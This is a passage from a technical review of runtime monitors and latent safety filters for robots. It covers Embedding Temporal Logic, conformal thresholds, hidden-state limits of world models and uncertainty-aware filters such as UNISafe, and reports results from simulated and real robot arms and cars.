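| No rules | 35.2 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 11.3 |

"At rest" covers only the frames the planner receives, and "full path" adds the straight line between the cube's positions before and after each push. The strictest reading gives 65.5%, slightly above the earlier 64.7%, because the table covers only this ban.

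The constrained agent's compliance ranges from 65.5% to 97.8%. This 32.3-point difference is larger than the gap between learned and perfect perception. Both figures are correct, so developers and critics could each quote the one that suits them. In 17.8% of episodes, the whole cube was legal in every frame the planner received, but the cube broke the rule between frames. A more accurate probe wouldn't reveal these violations unless the planner also checked the cube's path between frames.

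However, Waldner and colleagues only rescored the episodes. An agent designed for a looser reading might take shortcuts that this one avoided, so its compliance could be lower than the table suggests.

An experience report in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project that handled vague terms by formalising each of 111 German traffic rules in two versions, a strict one that reliably detects compliance and a loose one that reliably detects violations. If the same method were applied to the constrained agent, the strictest reading would confirm compliance in 65.5% of episodes and the loosest would confirm a violation in 2.2%, leaving 32.3% open to dispute. A planner that must avoid violations under any reading should enforce the strict version.

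### Predicates defined by photographs

A position probe can't determine whether a gripper is holding an object, so a rule about holding needs another learned component. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define predicates by example instead. The designer supplies one or more reference images of a situation, and a pretrained network encodes them as target vectors. For a new frame with the encoding z, the system finds the distance to the nearest target:

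δ(z) = min over targets z_g of ‖z − z_g‖

The predicate is true if δ(z) is at most a threshold ε. The definition also allows other distance measures and other ways of combining the targets. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) joins these predicates with the usual operators, such as "always" and "until".

DINO-WM scores plans by their distance from an encoded goal image, and AnySafe accepts a constraint as an image, so a designer can specify both the goal and the constraint with images. In ETL, the designer could write φ by defining c with photographs of the cube in the centre and k with photographs of it in the check-in cell.

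As in signal temporal logic, each predicate has a robustness score, here ε − δ(z). In an example by Kapoor and colleagues, the reference images show an object that the gripper is not grasping, and the formula requires this always to be true. The threshold is 0.409:

| Step | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest target | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Robustness | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |

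The formula therefore scores −0.018, a violation. (The paper prints −0.019.)

ETL monitors the robot but does not enforce the rule. It raises an alarm when the score for the observed frames becomes negative, and in the example the gripper has already grasped the object by then. A shield or planner would have to apply the predicates to predicted latent states, which would add the world model's errors. A planner could also find actions that exploit errors in the distance. Kapoor and colleagues did not test ETL in a shield or planner.

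### Setting the threshold

The threshold determines how similar a frame must be to the reference images for a positive reading. Kapoor and colleagues set it in two ways, both using labelled recordings. The first maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive readings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the monitor detects).

The second uses conformal prediction to limit missed detections. In each calibration recording, it finds the frame farthest from the target among those where the predicate is true. A threshold below this distance would miss that frame. With 40 recordings and an error level of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. If a new recording is exchangeable with the calibration recordings, the monitor detects every frame in it where the predicate is true with probability at least 90%.

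Kapoor and colleagues first tested both thresholds on 100 trajectories of a simulated car, 40 of which they used for calibration:

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car is at the goal | Best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Car is at the goal | Conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Car is near the obstacle | Best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Car is near the obstacle | Conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 |

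The conformal threshold improved recall for the goal but lowered precision somewhat. For the obstacle, where a missed detection is dangerous, recall fell slightly. This can happen because the conformal method guarantees only a minimum level of detection, which a threshold chosen for its F1 score may already exceed.

Predicates also differ in whether they need high recall or high precision. In φ, c needs high recall, but k needs high precision because a looser threshold makes a false check-in more likely. A designer would therefore have to calibrate the two in opposite directions, and the conformal method in the paper covers only c.

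The monitor agreed with the true state of the goal predicate in 98.6% of frames. The precision and recall figures imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so even a monitor that always output "no" would agree about 95% of the time. ETL also identified every episode in which the car visited two goals in the required order.

### Robot arms in simulation and on video

Kapoor and colleagues then compared ETL with two failure detectors that learn what successful runs look like and flag frames that look different. The table gives F1 scores for three simulated tasks:

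| Task | ETL, best F1 | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Picking and placing | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

With the conformal threshold, ETL's average fell to 0.789, about the same as logpZO's. In the pick-and-place task, this threshold again reduced recall, from 99.9% to 88.3% for grasping and from 100% to 91.6% for placing.

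The last tests used DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. On five recordings with two to four phases each, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.813 and identified the order of the phases in four of the five. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B had an average F1 score of 0.390, but it is a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

A second test on DROID had a much worse result. The monitor had to recognise when the gripper was holding an object and when it had released one, using 10 recordings for calibration and 15 for evaluation. For "released", recall was 100% but precision was only 16.2%. Agreement with the ground truth was 16.3%, almost the same as the precision, so the monitor must have reported a release in nearly every frame. It still got the order of events right in every recording, but a monitor that reports a release so often is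 almost certain to report one after a grasp.

Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. A single image can't show the difference, just as it can't show whether the cube has checked in. The designer could instead define "gripper open" with photographs and write the formula so that "gripper open" must come after "holding".

### Named predicates or reference images

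The two studies disagree about how to define predicates. Kapoor and colleagues argue that translating images into a fixed list of named facts requires extra components that are often expensive, brittle and poorly matched to the intended concept. New concepts may require new components. Waldner and colleagues reply that ETL "shifts the grounding problem rather than removing it". They prefer named predicates because an auditor can trace each decision to the facts behind it.

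The evidence supports both criticisms. The probe and world model reduced the pushing agent's compliance by 28 points. ETL doesn't need a separate classifier for each concept, but it still needs labelled data to set its thresholds and an encoder that places different situations far apart. For DROID, Kapoor and colleagues used an encoder trained on DROID itself because it separated situations better than general-purpose encoders such as DINOv2. They acknowledge that the method's performance depends on this separation and that people can't yet fully interpret its predicates. Neither study compares the two approaches on the same task.

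Named predicates have a practical advantage for hard constraints on position. Waldner and colleagues could express the system's error in metres and add a margin of 0.04 m. A designer using latent distances can't tell how many centimetres a margin of 0.02 represents. Reference images also don't specify whether a ban applies to the cube's centre or its whole footprint. That depends implicitly on the threshold and the labels used to set it, which makes the choice harder to notice and dispute.

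For a rule such as "don't spill the sweets", no simple measurement is available, and examples may be the only practical definition.

### Repeated checks

Grounding errors compound over repeated checks, as a model's errors do over repeated steps. Suppose a system misses 5% of forbidden pushes and the planner proposes ten of them during a task. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one push gets through is

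1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Real misses are often correlated because they share a cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car with a reflective surface, which can cause the same error in every frame. But errors caused by rain or snow can be independent between frames.

Correlation can reduce one risk while increasing another. The table compares independent misses with the extreme case in which a single cause makes the system miss either all ten checks or none:

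| | Independent misses | All or none |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss in ten checks | 40% | 5% |
| Ten misses in ten checks | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The first row matters when each check guards against a different forbidden push, because a single miss breaks the rule. The second row matters when a monitor has ten chances to notice the same hazard. Repeated checks protect very well against independent errors, but they give no protection if whatever caused the first miss is still present in later checks.

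The timing of missed detections also affects safety. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further, but the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. For example, at ten frames a second, a system that misses the vehicle in 5% of frames misses it five times in ten seconds. If the misses are isolated, each gap is brief, but if they are consecutive, a car moving at 10 m/s travels about 5 m without a detection.

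Treating correlated readings as independent can also make a system too confident. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a mining robot that can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. The robot estimates a 60% chance of gold in a cell that contains pyrite. Digging there again provides no new information, but a method that treats each reading as independent raises the probability that the robot has found gold to 84% after two digs and 99% after five. In the running example, repeated readings of the same misleading image could likewise produce a confident false check-in.

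One remedy is to check each action against several possible states. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use a perception network that returns a set of states, calibrated to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Their shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the cube might be in either cell 1 or cell 2, the shield would keep the centre closed. This approach can leave the robot with no permitted action, and a change in the robot's policy can break the exchangeability that the calibration requires.

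*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this second problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. These rates stay the same under a new policy, even if the robot visits some states more often. The method uses confidence intervals for the rates to track which states the robot could be in. This gives a guarantee over a limited number of steps, but only for systems with known dynamics and a finite number of states. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest test systems.

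Their model also assumes that the chance of each reading depends only on the current state. An error that persists because of a reflective surface violates this assumption unless the designer includes the surface in the state.

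## Measurements of what the learned model misses

A better classifier or threshold can correct a grounding error only if the latent state contains the information that the predicate needs. Suppose a robot holds an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and both look the same to the camera. The encoder then produces the same latent state for both. A latent safety filter scores an action using only this state and the action itself, so when the robot proposes to tilt the bottle, the filter has to treat both cases alike. If 50 out of 100 bottles are full, it has these options:

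| Filter's rule for this latent state | Spills | Harmless tilts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Always permit | 50 | 0 |
| Permit one time in ten | 5 | 45 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 50 |

The two kinds of error add up to 50 in every row, and no further training or calibration of the filter can reduce the total. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove more generally that if two states share the same latent state and an action is safe in only one of them, every such filter is wrong about at least one. They also note that the remedy depends on where the information is lost. If the encoder drops a difference that the image shows, a second encoder can recover it from the same image. If the image never showed the difference, as with the bottle, the robot needs another source of information.

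### Heat and rice that the camera can't see

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a real robot arm on two tasks, one with a hidden temperature and one with a hidden bottle of rice. In the first, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. A colour camera shows melted wax but not its temperature, which an infrared camera can measure. The arm would leave the pan on the hotplate unless a safety filter intervened. In 20 trials each, a filter that used both cameras lifted the pan every time, while one that used only the colour camera lifted it 15% of the time.

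In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle. The colour camera shows a spill once it has happened, but it can't show whether the bottle contains rice, though a touch sensor on the gripper gives some indication. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model without touch readings assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch readings did so only once.

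To measure what each sensor reveals, Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the safety label Y from the encoded observation X. They used it to estimate

I(Y; X) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation and I(Y; X) is the reduction in uncertainty that the observation provides. A value of 0 means that the observation provides no information about the label, and 1 means that it settles the label. The estimate is a lower bound, because the encoding may contain information that a linear probe can't extract.

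| Sensor | Wax: uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: uncertainty removed | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 22% | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Infrared or touch | 80% | 97% | 22% | 84% |
| Both | 85% | 98% | 97% | 99.5% |

Accuracy greatly overstates the colour camera's performance on the wax task. If 90% of frames are safe, a probe that always predicts "safe" is 90% accurate but removes no uncertainty about which ones are unsafe. On the rice task, the colour camera scores well because the label marks spills that are already visible.

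In a second test, Kim and colleagues therefore had each model predict safety labels 16 steps ahead and compared them with the true labels. On the wax task, the colour-only model wrongly predicted a violation in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one case, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. On the rice task, the two models had almost the same overall score, even though they had behaved very differently on the robot. The difference appeared only when their predictions disagreed, and in those cases the model with touch readings was right about 75% of the time. Averaging over held-out recordings can therefore hide the most important failures.

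In a simulated version of the wax task, a vehicle started on a hot patch and had to leave before it overheated, but its colour images showed burn damage only after it had left. A filter that used only colour images could not detect the heat and learned to keep the vehicle on the patch, where it overheated without visible damage. A filter with infrared images drove it off in time.

### What the remedies achieved

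For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained a world model that receives only colour images but must also reconstruct the infrared images, so the infrared camera is needed only for training. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The colour images still didn't show the temperature, so the filter learned to lift but not exactly when. Assuming image brightness rises evenly over the infrared camera's range of 57–77°C, this filter intervened at about 67°C on average, with a standard deviation of 4°C, and the filter with both cameras intervened at about 71°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. Every trial required a lift, so lifting too early didn't count against the filter, but on a real stove it could leave the food undercooked.

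For the rice task, they left the model alone and used conformal prediction to set the filter's threshold, aiming to permit at most 12% of the tilts that would cause a spill. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

| Filter | Full bottles tilted | Empty bottles tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The colour-only filter permitted similar shares of harmful and harmless tilts, as expected from the argument about identical latent states. Calibration brought the spill rate close to the target, but the filter then refused 82% of the harmless tilts. Adding touch readings removed about half of these refusals without causing more spills. There were still seven spills in 50 trials, which is far too many for a hard constraint.

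### Failures that leave no trace

One might hope that a monitor could detect missing information by comparing the model's predictions with what follows. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that this can be impossible. Their system has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The encoder keeps only x₁, and x₂ grows by itself without affecting x₁. The system is safe while

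h = 1 − x₁ − x₂

is at least zero. (The paper allows any positive weight on x₂.)

Suppose x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ doubles every second. If x₂ starts at 0, h stays at 1 forever. If x₂ starts at 0.01, h becomes negative after about 6.6 seconds. A world model can predict x₁ with zero error in both runs. Both runs also produce the same latent states and actions, so a monitor that uses only that history cannot distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one.

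This is a worst case, and hidden information doesn't always make safety impossible to guarantee. If x₂ influences x₁, a monitor can infer it from how x₁ moves. If x₂ shrinks towards a limited range, the designer can add a safety margin for it. For the second case, Mootz and colleagues prove that

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

where γ is the largest error in the model's predicted rate of change and L is the steepest slope of the latent safety score. The rate α limits how quickly the filter lets this score fall. D is the furthest that true safety can drop below a reference value among states with the same latent state.

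For example, if L is 1, γ is 0.02 and α is 0.5, the first term is 0.04. If hidden differences can reduce safety by 0.3, the total is 0.34, and the designer has to tighten the constraint by that amount and check that the filter can still enforce it. A test of the model's accuracy would measure only the 0.04. Similarly, in tests on a simulated cart and pole, the encoders that gave a useful safety bound could be identified from D but not from the model error.

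### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

Computing D requires the true states, which a designer often doesn't have. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian instead use recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous. An image encoder almost never produces exactly the same latent state twice, so they group similar latent states into clusters and similar actions into bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous action.

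| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse cells B and C to stop every recorded hazard. Those cells contain 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 60%, the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while stopping every hazard. But the overlap is the same whether a cell contains one hazard or many. If the filter allowed cell B, it would miss one hazard and refuse only 10% of the safe actions.

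The overlap also depends on cell size, and would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell. It can therefore be used to compare encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can do better than the overlap suggests by classifying actions in the same cell differently.

The experiment used a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze to a goal given as an image. A block sits in a random place, visible in the camera images but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. The study labels an action hazardous if the ball hits the block or a wall, either while the action lasts or while the ball brakes afterwards. The study compared three ways to use the safety labels:

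- **Classifier only:** the world model trains without the labels and stays frozen, and a classifier learns from its latent states.
- **Joint training:** the world model learns to predict the safety labels as well as the next latent state.
- **Separate encoder:** the world model stays frozen, and a second encoder learns from the labels alone.

All three filters used conformal thresholds set to accept 2% of hazards. The study also included 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with an action that was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

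| Measure | Classifier only | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs distinguished | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The frozen world model had dropped the block from its latent state. The classifier trained on it rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. This filter still met its 2% target on average because most hazards came from the walls, but it missed 15% of the hazards caused by the block.

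The study then ran the planner with each filter. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, it reached the same share of goals and collided in 7% of episodes. The other two designs reduced collisions to 4% and 1% of episodes, but they stopped the planner so often that it reached only 39% and 32% of the goals.

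The refusals depend on how a classifier is trained as well as on what information it receives. A classifier given the true positions of the ball and block had all the relevant information, yet it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The comparison covers only one maze, with a single training run for each of the first two designs. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave hardware tests to future work, as well as extending the guarantee from the random actions used in calibration to the actions a planner proposes.

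### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can predict the wrong future even when its latent state contains everything relevant. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car suddenly jumps to a safe place, and a filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the area is harmless.

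Their system, UNISafe, trains several small networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where they have data and disagree elsewhere. UNISafe treats strong disagreement as a failure, just like a spill or a collision, by changing the margin function to

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ(z) is the ordinary safety score, u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scale factor. For example, if ℓ is 0.8, u is 0.7, ε is 0.5 and κ is 1, the new score is −0.2 and the prediction counts as unsafe. The filter then learns to avoid actions that lead towards unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

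Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on recordings of familiar situations. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar prediction for an unfamiliar one, but not how often the networks agree on a wrong prediction, which is the more dangerous error. In one test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% at a threshold 0.3 higher.

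In a simulated task, an arm had to pull out the middle block of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but it intervened in 38% of steps instead of 7%. A version that also counted the task's inherent randomness as uncertainty had slightly fewer failures (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the ordinary filter. They acknowledge that the complete filter has no formal guarantee and that a familiar prediction can still be wrong.

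*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using disagreement between networks as a warning sign. It tested the type of world model used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, its predictions could drift back towards familiar latent states while the real system went elsewhere. The networks then agreed again, even though the prediction was still wrong. The paper describes its plots of this drift as observations rather than definitive findings.

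UNISafe has some protection against this because the safety Bellman equation keeps the lowest score along a rollout, so a single step with strong disagreement still counts after the networks agree again. But if the disagreement never exceeds the threshold, the filter has no warning.

### Comparing predictions with the next image

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal measure the model's errors directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new image:

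eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

Adaptive conformal prediction turns the recent errors into a radius, and the filter searches for the lowest safety value V within this radius of the next predicted state. For example, suppose V is 0.5 at the predicted state and falls by 0.3 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. The lowest value is then 0.2 within a radius of 1 and −0.1 within a radius of 2. If the filter requires a value above 0.15, it permits the action in the first case and switches to the fallback policy in the second. A fixed upper limit on the radius keeps the search near the prediction. The filter uses this limit as the radius at the start, when it has no recent errors.

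Cao and Bansal tested the idea on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. With UNISafe, the networks' predictions continued to agree, and the car hit an obstacle. The new filter detected the growing prediction error and steered the car away in time.

Their hardware test used a robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in all. On ordinary throws, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many failures, but the other two mostly did not. When camera images reached the world model ten frames late, or about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

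The results were more mixed in a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model with delays and changes in timing. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. The new filter completed the most runs safely.

Their theorem concerns how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot breaks the rule. For a run of T steps with the hardware settings, it states that the error exceeds the radius in at most

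20% + 25% + 17/T

of the steps, with a probability of at least 75%. For 100 steps, that allows errors outside the radius in 62% of them. The theorem also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, which may fail once the filter itself starts changing the robot's actions. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee.

The filter needs at least one observed error before it can widen the radius beyond what earlier errors justify. That may be too late if the first error makes a failure unavoidable. The filter also can't detect information that never reaches the latent state. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the prediction and the next encoding agree perfectly while the system becomes unsafe.

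### Why a low prediction loss is not enough

Developers often compare world models by their average prediction error. Suppose model A has an error of 0.01 on 990 routine driving steps and 1.0 on ten near-collisions, while model B has an error of 0.03 on all 1,000 steps. Model A has the lower average, at about 0.02, but its predictions are much worse than model B's in the near-collisions, where a safety filter is needed.

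*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* studies this problem in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Its benchmark takes a recorded situation and checks whether each route and speed a planner could choose is safe over a short period. The choices include actions the recorded driver never took, which ordinary prediction tests leave out. A model trained only on positive examples had very low validation loss but still often classified dangerous choices as safe. Training with explicit risk variables and rule-based penalties substantially reduced these errors on held-out data.

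The training data can also cause the problem. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) finds that existing models, trained mostly on routine driving, tend to predict overly optimistic futures in dangerous scenes. The paper's own model, trained on both routine driving and videos of real accidents, predicted collisions more faithfully, with a relatively low false-alarm rate. Using its predictions to choose actions improved safety.

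The evidence on latent safety filters comes from simulators and laboratory robots, so it provides no failure rates for routine operation.
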